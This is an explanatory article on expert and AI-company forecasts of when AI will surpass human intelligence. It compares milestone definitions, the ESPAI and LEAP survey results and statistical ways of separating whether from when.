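# Whether and when AI will surpass human intelligence: what expert surveys and AI company researchers say

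## What does it mean for AI to surpass human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) surpassing human intelligence usually means that machines do intellectual work better than people do. Computers overtook humans at arithmetic long ago and at chess in the 1990s, but the phrase refers to a wider range of abilities. AI researchers, professional forecasters and AI company staff have predicted for decades when this will happen, and many of them describe it as a matter of "when, not if".

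The phrase "when AI surpasses human intelligence" implies that this will happen and that only the date is uncertain. But a person's view on whether it will happen doesn't determine their view on when. Someone might think that machines will certainly outdo people, but not for centuries. Someone else might think that they probably never will, but that if they do, it will be within ten years.

Public statements about AI surpassing human intelligence mostly give a date rather than a definition. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the near future, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence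 are different events, and the largest surveys of AI researchers ask about a third.

### The milestones that people date

**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is a term from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 survey's definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a very high bar, because a machine doesn't meet it if it needs a human supervisor or costs more than a human worker. Respondents were told to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that human science continues without major disruption.

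**Full automation of labor (FAOL)** applies the same idea to jobs. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have put HLMI and FAOL decades apart, although one would expect them to arrive at about the same time because jobs consist largely of tasks.

HLMI has a second definition that is much easier to meet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace it to an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, where HLMI meant a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Anyone comparing forecast dates across surveys has to check which definition the respondents saw.

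**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter ties it to "most economically valuable work" without specifying what counts as "most". In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed comparing AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that this gives scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for its successor GPT-5, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. A group at Google DeepMind instead grades systems by level and includes a scale for how independently they work.

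**Superintelligence** is a more advanced level of AI. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reserves the word for AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It calls systems that are merely better than the top experts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Other writers use "superintelligence" more loosely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, counts a system that can fully automate AI research as a form of superintelligence, regardless of its other abilities.

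The AI Futures Project calls that last system a **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)**. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the milestone at the point where a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI to help them. Forecasters single out AI research because an AI that can do it can work on its own successor.

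A system could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a company builds an AI that beats the top human expert at every job people do on a computer and costs little to run, but nobody has built a robot that would let it do skilled manual work. In 2023, ESPAI respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks. One was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which this AI could not do.

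| Milestone | Does the imagined system pass? |
| --- | --- |
| SAR | Yes. AI research is work on a computer. |
| TED-AI | Yes. The comparison covers cognitive tasks only. |
| Superintelligence | Only if it beats the experts by a wide margin. |
| AGI, as a well-educated adult's cognition | Almost certainly. |
| AGI, as most economically valuable work | It depends on how much of that work is manual. |
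| HLMI | No. Wiring a house is a task. |
| FAOL | No. Electrician is an occupation. |

The claim that AI has overtaken the best human minds could be true before the event in the ESPAI questions happens. People disagree about how much later that event would come. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to the broader milestones, because each generation of AI would help build the next.

Grace and colleagues suspect that some survey respondents thought of physical work when asked about occupations but forgot about it when asked about tasks. If so, some of the HLMI forecasts are really forecasts of something closer to TED-AI.

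### Feasible, built and used

A milestone can also have different dates, depending on whether it means that AI could do a task, that someone has built a system to do it, or that people have adopted that system. ESPAI respondents read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For the 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to, so such a forecast can come true even if no one builds the system.

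Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the arrival of an AI capability. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Next, companies put it into products that many people use. Last, it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Some definitions are based only on effects. For example, "transformative AI", a term from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of its test scores.

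The gaps between the stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors took two to four decades to follow. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be so slow, since companies can deliver software over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. But widespread use does not guarantee an economic effect. In November 2026, an expert panel published the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The panel found that AI's economic impact did not yet show in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

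This explains some of the apparent disagreement between professions, because computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues give an example in which one person predicts AGI by 2030, another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both could be right. They add that much disagreement remains even among people who share a definition, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

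The distinction between HLMI being feasible and existing matters for whether AI will surpass human intelligence, as well as when. If several companies could build HLMI in 2035 but a treaty stopped them, a forecast that it would be feasible by then would be right, while a forecast that it would exist would be wrong. Lifland and colleagues forecast when it will exist, so they make their dates conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

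### What a forecast looks like

Careful forecasters give probabilities for a range of years, usually as cumulative probabilities, which are the chances that the event will have happened by each year. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Cumulative probability |
| --- | --- |
| 2030 | 12% |
| 2035 | 32% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2075 | 70% |
| 2100 | 75% |

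The median date is the year in which the figure reaches 50%, here 2045, but she gives that particular year a chance of only about 2%. Her most likely years are in the early 2030s, a decade before her median. She puts 20 percentage points on the five years from 2031 to 2035, or 4 points a year, and 18 points on the ten years after that, or less than 2 points a year. The most likely year comes before the median whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates, and readers of real forecasts have confused the two. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

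The median also doesn't show how sure a forecaster is. Another person with a median of 2045 might give a 1% chance by 2030 and a 99% chance by 2060. The invented forecast reaches only 75% by 2100. The remaining 25% covers both later dates and the possibility that the event never happens, and the table doesn't separate the two.

Researchers have to build such curves from a few survey answers. In ESPAI, each respondent supplies three points. Half of the respondents are given a set of years, such as 10 and 20 years ahead, and state a probability for each. The other half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and state a year for each. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's points, producing a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and then average the curves.

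The median of that average can be a date that no respondent would give as their own median. If one respondent gives an 80% chance by 2047 and another gives 20%, the average for 2047 is 50%, though neither of them thinks the odds are even. A survey's median can therefore come from a group that agrees or one that is divided.

### Whose opinions people collect

Published AI researchers are the largest group. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, for the 2023 round of ESPAI, the organisers wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. These researchers know the technology and have followed its progress closely. But Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical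 factors that speed AI up or hold it back. Most of them also work outside the few companies that build the most capable models.

Staff at AI companies see models before release and know how much of the research AI already does, while outsiders have to guess from indirect signs. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4%. They then moved their dates much earlier. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for some time, and that people should have believed them. But the companies' claims call for caution because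 staff often own shares in their employer, and a company that is raising money gains when investors think its product will soon change the world.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually about politics or economics over a year or two. They have less reason than company staff to want a particular answer, and they are practiced at turning hunches into probabilities. It is unclear how well this skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

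AI safety specialists study how advanced AI could go wrong, and many of them forecast when it will arrive because their plans depend on how much time is left. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, publish their models and assumptions, so critics can change a number and see how the forecast changes, which they can't do with a survey answer. But people who think powerful AI is a century away have little reason to enter the field, so safety specialists' forecasts that it will arrive soon partly reflect who joins. Safety specialists and AI company researchers also overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, used to work at OpenAI.

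### What AI can do in December 2026

The systems these people now have in mind are far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later. By April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, succeeding four times out of five. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the findings of the Stanford panel, which lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that AI is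 already transforming. In forecasting, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI programs, although four of the professionals individually beat every program. Yet no system has reached HLMI or FAOL, and none is a superhuman AI researcher, since the companies that build AI still depend on human researchers. Todd adds that AI has not had a large effect on GDP or employment so far.

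## How does asking whether differ from asking when?

A forecast of when AI will surpass human intelligence combines two judgements, and a short formula separates them:

F(t) = p × G(t)

F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t. Asking whether it will happen means estimating p, the probability that it ever does. Asking when means estimating G(t), the probability that it has happened by year t if it ever happens. Because G(t) covers only the case where the event happens, it eventually rises to 100%, while F(t) rises only to p.

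Two people can give the same probability of HLMI by a particular year and still disagree about whether it will ever happen. Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance that machines ever reach HLMI and, if they do, an 80% chance that it happens by 2045. Ben is certain that they will reach it, but gives only a 40% chance by 2045. Both therefore give a 40% chance of HLMI by 2045. If that year passes without HLMI, Ana should lower her probability of it ever happening to about 17%, while Ben will remain certain.

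### Patients who never relapse

Doctors treating cancer also need to know both whether a patient's cancer will come back and, if so, when. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as death or relapse, traditionally answered only the second question. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* explains that the field's classical methods assume every patient will have the event if followed for long enough. That assumption is wrong if treatment cures some patients. About 75 years ago, statisticians introduced models that allow for a cure, according to *Incorporating the possibility of cure into network meta-analyses*.

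*Dynamic Prediction in Mixture Cure Models* (Cipriani, Alfò and Signorelli, 2026) describes a common version of the cure model, which divides patients into the cured, who will never relapse, and the uncured, who may. One equation gives p, the probability that a patient is uncured (the "incidence"). Another gives the timing of relapse among the uncured (the "latency"), and G(t) is the chance that an uncured patient has relapsed by time t. The chance that a patient has not relapsed by time t is then 1 − p + p × (1 − G(t)), since that patient is either cured or uncured but yet to relapse. The chance that a patient has relapsed by then is therefore p × G(t).

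With enough patients, researchers can estimate both parts from data. If the share of patients without a relapse stops falling and stays level for years, that level is an estimate of the share who are cured, as *A Comparison between Cure Model and Recursive Partitioning* explains. Even then, the estimate can be unstable and very sensitive to the choice of model, according to *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*.

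AI has only one history, and the event hasn't happened in it yet. A patient in remission can look the same whether she is cured or will relapse next year, and a doctor who had only ever seen one patient couldn't work out a cure rate. Similarly, p for AI can't be calculated from past cases, so it is a degree of belief that people have to support with arguments.

### The LEAP forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute asks about p and G separately in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers track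 how individuals change their minds. For example, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

Wave 8 of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a lower bar than HLMI because it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

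In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability that it would happen. Assuming it does, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

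The formula turns the experts' two answers into one forecast, taking p as the chance before 2100.

| Year | G: chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | F: overall chance by then | Chance it still happens before 2100, if it hasn't by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 50% |

The overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. For the overall chance, F, to reach 50%, the conditional chance, G, has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between G's values for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median date is near 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute headed this result with "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and left out the condition. A reader who takes 2050 as the date by which the panel sees a 50% chance is about seven years too early.

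The last column shows how the 80% should change as years pass without AGI. Of the 80 percentage points, 60 are for arrival by 2065. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the remaining 20 points for arrival before 2100 equal the 20 points for no arrival before 2100, so the chance that it arrives before 2100 is 50%.

These calculations multiply one panel median by another, and the result may not match a typical panellist's view. For example, three panellists might put the chance that AGI ever comes at 90%, 80% and 30%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own two figures gives overall chances of AGI by 2050 of 81%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%. Experts on the real panel do differ a lot. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from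 disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The question also depends on the panel's future judgment of AI, which may be wrong. Panellists could take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or a majority could accept one that doesn't. A similar question caused trouble in an earlier wave, when the institute asked what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after criticism in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that most of the panel will agree that a system meets the definition.

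The 80% stops at 2100, too, so the other 20% mixes "later" with "never".

### Certain to happen, but at what date?

With p at 100%, the forecast depends only on G. In the simplest case, the event has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. If the median wait is m years, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − (1/2)^(t/m).

| Within | Median wait of 20 years | Median wait of 200 years |
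| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 29% | 3.4% |
| 20 years | 50% | 6.7% |
| 100 years | 97% | 29% |
| 1,000 years | practically 100% | 97% |

Both columns approach 100%, so in both cases p is 1 and the event is a matter of "when, not if". But the first forecast gives a government good reason to prepare within the decade, while under the second it could reasonably spend the money on something else.

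The same arithmetic shows how little one can infer from the LEAP answers about whether the panel thinks AGI may never arrive. A panellist who is certain that AGI will come, and gives it a chance of about 2.2% each year, has a median wait of 32 years. She would answer 80% to LEAP's first question, because a fifth of her probability lies after 2100. For the second, she would give a 25% chance by about 2037, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2068. The panel's years were 2039, 2050 and 2065, so its answers are about what one would expect from someone certain that AGI will eventually arrive.

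Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a more complex case, an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating because AI helps to build its own successors. In their model, ideas arrive at random times and each one multiplies the capability of AI software. The outcome depends on r, the ratio of the returns to extra research effort to the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Capability never becomes infinite if r is 1 or less. If r is above 1, it is certain to do so within a finite time, and the random timing of ideas affects only the date.

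The range of dates can still be wide. In an example from Li and colleagues, r is 1.39, each idea doubles capability, and the first idea takes 4.5 months on average. The mean wait for the explosion is 19 months, and the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Physical limits would keep any real system from reaching infinite capability.

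An event can even be certain to happen and have an infinite average wait. In the model, this happens if a forecaster knows that r is above 1 but can't rule out that it is only barely above. At long waits, the chance that the explosion still hasn't happened then halves only each time the wait doubles, whereas in the first column of the table above it halves every 20 years. Extremely long waits are rare, but long enough to make the average infinite.

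The model can't show whether AI will surpass people, because its assumptions already imply that AI will. In the model, every idea is an improvement and ideas never run out, so AI eventually passes any fixed level of ability, even if r is below 1. The ratio r determines only whether there is an explosion.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Most news about AI progress is mainly evidence about G. In Wave 8, LEAP panellists forecast how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert takes. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress that fast is a stronger reason to move one's dates earlier than to raise p, particularly for someone whose doubts are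 about abilities that software tasks don't test.

Evidence about permanent obstacles affects p. A convincing argument that no machine could ever do some human job would lower p for HLMI, and finding a mistake in the argument would raise it again. The dates in G could stay the same in both cases, because G covers only futures in which HLMI arrives. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would also lower p, while a ten-year pause would mostly delay the dates.

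Some evidence bears on both questions. In the model that Li and colleagues built, a slower first doubling affects only the timing. If it took 9 months on average instead of 4.5, all the waits would be twice as long, but the explosion would be just as certain. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find affects both timing and likelihood, because it lowers r. With r at 1.1 instead of 1.39 and the first doubling still at 4.5 months, the mean wait rises from 19 months to about five and a half years. If r falls a little further, to 1, the explosion never happens. So a discovery about research productivity could seem to make only the early dates less likely when it also makes the explosion itself less likely.

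Asking whether AGI will arrive by a fixed date further confuses the two questions. Someone who is certain that AGI will come, but expects a median wait of 200 years with the same chance of arrival each year, would give it only about a 23% chance before 2100. If she then saw faster progress and cut her median wait to 20 years, her answer would rise to 92%. She would seem to have become more confident that AGI will ever come, although only her expected timing had changed.

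### Why no passing date refutes "eventually"

Years in which nothing happens are also evidence. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work through a puzzle about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The chance that it is in the desk falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four and 33% after seven. Both changes are correct, though people find this strange. Each empty drawer gives the searcher more reason to think the letter is outside the desk, but also leaves fewer drawers where it could be.

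The LEAP forecast works the same way. Reaching 2065 corresponds to having opened six of the eight drawers, and at that point the puzzle and the table above both give 50%.

None of this affects a person who starts out certain. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl and smashes them one after another. Finding some of them empty gives him no reason to doubt that the pearl is in one of the rest. If all six were empty, he would learn that he was wrong. But when someone says that AI will surpass humans eventually and gives no latest date, no amount of waiting can prove them wrong.

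For people who do have doubts, the effect of waiting depends on G. Suppose two people both start with a p of 80% and assume that, if the event is ever going to happen, its chance is the same each year. After a century in which it hasn't happened, the one who expected a median wait of 20 years should have lowered p to 11%, while the one who expected a median wait of 200 years should still have p at 74%. So a long record of missed predictions is weaker evidence against AI than it may seem. *Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the letter puzzle to checking every year whether AI has been created, and argues that the result answers a common way of mocking old technology forecasts. A missed date should lower p a lot only for someone who had put most of their probability before that date.

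Waiting can refute a forecast only if the forecast names a date. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed and the population is still finite, so the curve was wrong. If they had said only that the population would become infinite one day, waiting could not have refuted them, but people would still have rejected the claim because the Earth has limited room and food. The claim that AI will surpass humans eventually should be judged in the same way, by arguments about what is possible and what people will choose to do.

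### "If science continues undisrupted"

ESPAI respondents are told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption," so all their HLMI answers are conditional forecasts. This assumption removes part of the whether question, because a nuclear war or some other catastrophe could end AI research and prevent HLMI from ever arriving.

Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI is 95% likely if science continues, but sees a 10% chance that a disaster ends AI research for good before anyone reaches HLMI. Her real p is 90% of 95%, or about 86%, but under the question's instruction she would answer 95%. A disaster that only set research back by thirty years would change her dates instead, and the instruction excludes that too. It may not exclude a treaty to stop AI development, since some respondents might not call that a negative disruption.

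AI Impacts didn't attach this condition to the question about FAOL. Grace and colleagues mention this difference as one possible reason why respondents put FAOL so much later than HLMI, but it is unlikely to be the main one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the average forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but FAOL only a 20% chance by 2051. The missing condition could explain that gap by itself only if respondents thought a major disruption before 2047 was at least 60% likely.

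### Curves that always reach 100%

AI Impacts' analysis of the answers removes more of the whether question. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers. Gamma curves always rise to 100%, so fitting one assumes that p in the formula is 1.

Some respondents tried to say that HLMI might never come. When asked for the year in which the probability would reach a given level, they typed "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number made no difference to their results, which isn't surprising. Suppose someone gives ordinary dates for 10% and 50% and "never" for 90%. A curve that fits the first two answers is practically at 100% long before the hundred-millionth year and misses the third answer by only ten percentage points, so it doesn't reflect the respondent's belief that HLMI might never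 come.

Curve fitting can remove respondents' doubts even when nobody enters "never". A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. In an example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%, reducing the doubt from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski's own curves match all three answers, but they also end at 100% because they are distributions over dates.

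The assumption matters little for the next few decades, where most of the curves have to stay close to the respondents' answers. It matters much more after the last year AI Impacts asked about, which was 40 years ahead for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Among respondents who gave probabilities for set years, the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%. They had no way to say whether the other 90% meant "later" or "never", and the fitted curves count all of it as "later".

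## When do surveyed AI researchers expect it?

In the third wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), conducted in October 2023, AI researchers' average forecast was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2047 and a 50% chance that full automation of labor (FAOL) would be feasible by 2116. The curves used to calculate these dates assume that both milestones will arrive eventually, so the dates are not evidence about whether they will.

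Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all four waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, her team wrote individually to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, instead of circulating a link or choosing experts by reputation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the questions have stayed almost identical, so changes in wording can't explain much of any change in the predicted dates. In trials, respondents explained aloud what they took each question to mean as they worked through the survey.

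No respondent saw every question. In 2023 a random draw decided who got which, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. These are the average forecasts from the first three waves:

| Survey taken | Authors invited from | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | two conferences | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | two conferences | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
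| October 2023 | five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

### Six years with little change

The 352 researchers in the first survey wave expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years and the automation of all jobs in about 120. Six years later, the forecast date for HLMI had moved by only one year. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later revisited the first-wave forecasts.

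Respondents in 2022 gave roughly the same calendar date as those in the earlier survey, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37. Critics of AI forecasting say that experts always predict the event will be the same number of years away, but in that case the 2022 respondents would have answered 2067.

Other forecasts from the same period moved later. The date for FAOL was 28 years later than it had been in 2016. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 18 narrower tasks included in the survey from the start, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys than in 2016 and three had earlier ones. Among four occupations, researchers gave later dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date for AI researchers.

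A separate survey from 2019 supports this. Baobao Zhang and colleagues re-surveyed people who had given forecasts in 2016. The respondents' date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. ESPAI doesn't follow a fixed panel, so its results can change between waves because different people replied. Zhang's comparison avoids this problem, although people who agree to answer twice may not be typical. It suggests that ESPAI's forecast may have moved later and then back between the waves that gave 2061 and 2060.

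OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends, in 2020, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In both surveys, most researchers thought that progress in their own areas was speeding up. Grace and colleagues asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of each respondent's time in the field. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. In 2022, a smaller majority of 56% chose the second half and 18% the first.

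AI researchers can see their field accelerating and still not bring their dates forward, because their forecasts may already allow for fast progress. They should move their dates earlier only if progress is faster than they expected, and for most of them that doesn't seem to have happened between 2016 and 2022.

### Thirteen years earlier in one wave

OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months after the 2022 survey and almost a year before the 2023 survey. The launch is an obvious possible cause of the shift to earlier dates, and Grace and colleagues mention it as part of an eventful year of broad progress in AI.

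The evidence counts against most of the simpler explanations for the change. The organisers had widened the invitations from two venues to six, but respondents from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, so the wider sample does not seem to explain it. Chance is also unlikely. Grace and colleagues ran a significance test on the HLMI dates given by respondents who had named years for set probabilities. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found would have come up about once in ten thousand surveys.

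The format of the question can't explain the drop either. Respondents who are given years and asked for probabilities always predict later dates than those who are given probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, the first group put HLMI 34 years away, twice as far as the second group did. That was still sooner than the 37 years in the 2022 forecast, which combined both formats.

So researchers' opinions did change, though how much is harder to judge, because "thirteen years" makes the shift sound larger than it was. In 2022 the average forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2047, and the actual 2022 forecast for that year was probably somewhat higher, since such curves usually climb faster at first. The 2023 forecast for 2047 was 50%. The typical respondent had become moderately more confident that HLMI would arrive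 by the middle of the century, and because the curve is shallow there, a moderate change in probability moves the median date a long way.

The waits also shrank by similar proportions. The wait until the 50% point fell by about 35% for both HLMI and FAOL, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. The narrower tasks moved much less in absolute terms. Of the 32 that appeared in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average date came forward by just one year. Because the surveys were more than a year apart, the average wait for these tasks fell by about two years, which is also close to a third for a task that had seemed six or seven years away.

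This is what one would expect if researchers had concluded that AI in general was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought. That change would take two years off a forecast of six years and nearly 50 off a forecast of 142. If so, the 48-year drop for FAOL doesn't mean that researchers learned something specific about the last jobs to be automated, because the same speedup takes more years off a longer forecast.

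The researchers may or may not have been right to take the news that way. Besides new models, the year brought two widely signed open letters about AI's dangers and many government hearings, and this publicity may have influenced them too. A date that can move thirteen years earlier in little over a year doesn't rest on much hard evidence. Either the 2022 respondents had overlooked a lot that they could have known, or the 2023 respondents made too much of one eventful year. Progress since then makes the first explanation more likely.

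Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If a researcher has worked on machine translation for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time, then at the same speed it needs another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042 when counted from 2023. That is close to the direct forecast for HLMI and far from the one for FAOL. The projection ignores acceleration, which most respondents reported and which would bring the date closer. On the other hand, it covers only the respondents' own areas, and HLMI requires every task.

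### After HLMI

The survey also has questions about superintelligence, a further step. One presents the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Respondents were more cautious when Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities at set times after HLMI. The median chance of a dramatic increase in the worldwide pace of technology was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A respondent who held these views and expected HLMI in 2047 would give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2049 and a 60% chance by 2077. The views of Mowshowitz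 and others who expect AI to improve very quickly once it can do AI research are therefore far from the median respondent's.

These answers about how quickly anything would follow from HLMI have hardly changed since 2016, even though researchers changed their minds in 2023 about when HLMI would come. The only median that moved rose from 50% to 60%.

### The 85% who did not reply

About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey took part. One reader, commenting on a summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), argued that this was too few. The reader suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

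A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, but the distortion can then be large. If the 85% who didn't answer would have given HLMI an average chance of 40% by 2047, rather than the respondents' 50%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, and the true median date would be years later. Thousands of replies from an unrepresentative group wouldn't fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of that group's opinion.

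AI Impacts first defends ESPAI's response rate. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A recent survey of similar size, also of AI researchers, got 4%. These comparisons show that ESPAI's response rate was good for a survey of its kind, but not that its respondents were representative, since the other surveys may be biased too.

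The measures against bias are better evidence. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each and sent repeated reminders, which in 2022 roughly doubled the response rate from the 8 or 9% who answered the first message. Payment and reminders help because they bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. They most often skipped the question about how many years it would take until AI could do the job of an AI researcher, but 90% still answered it.

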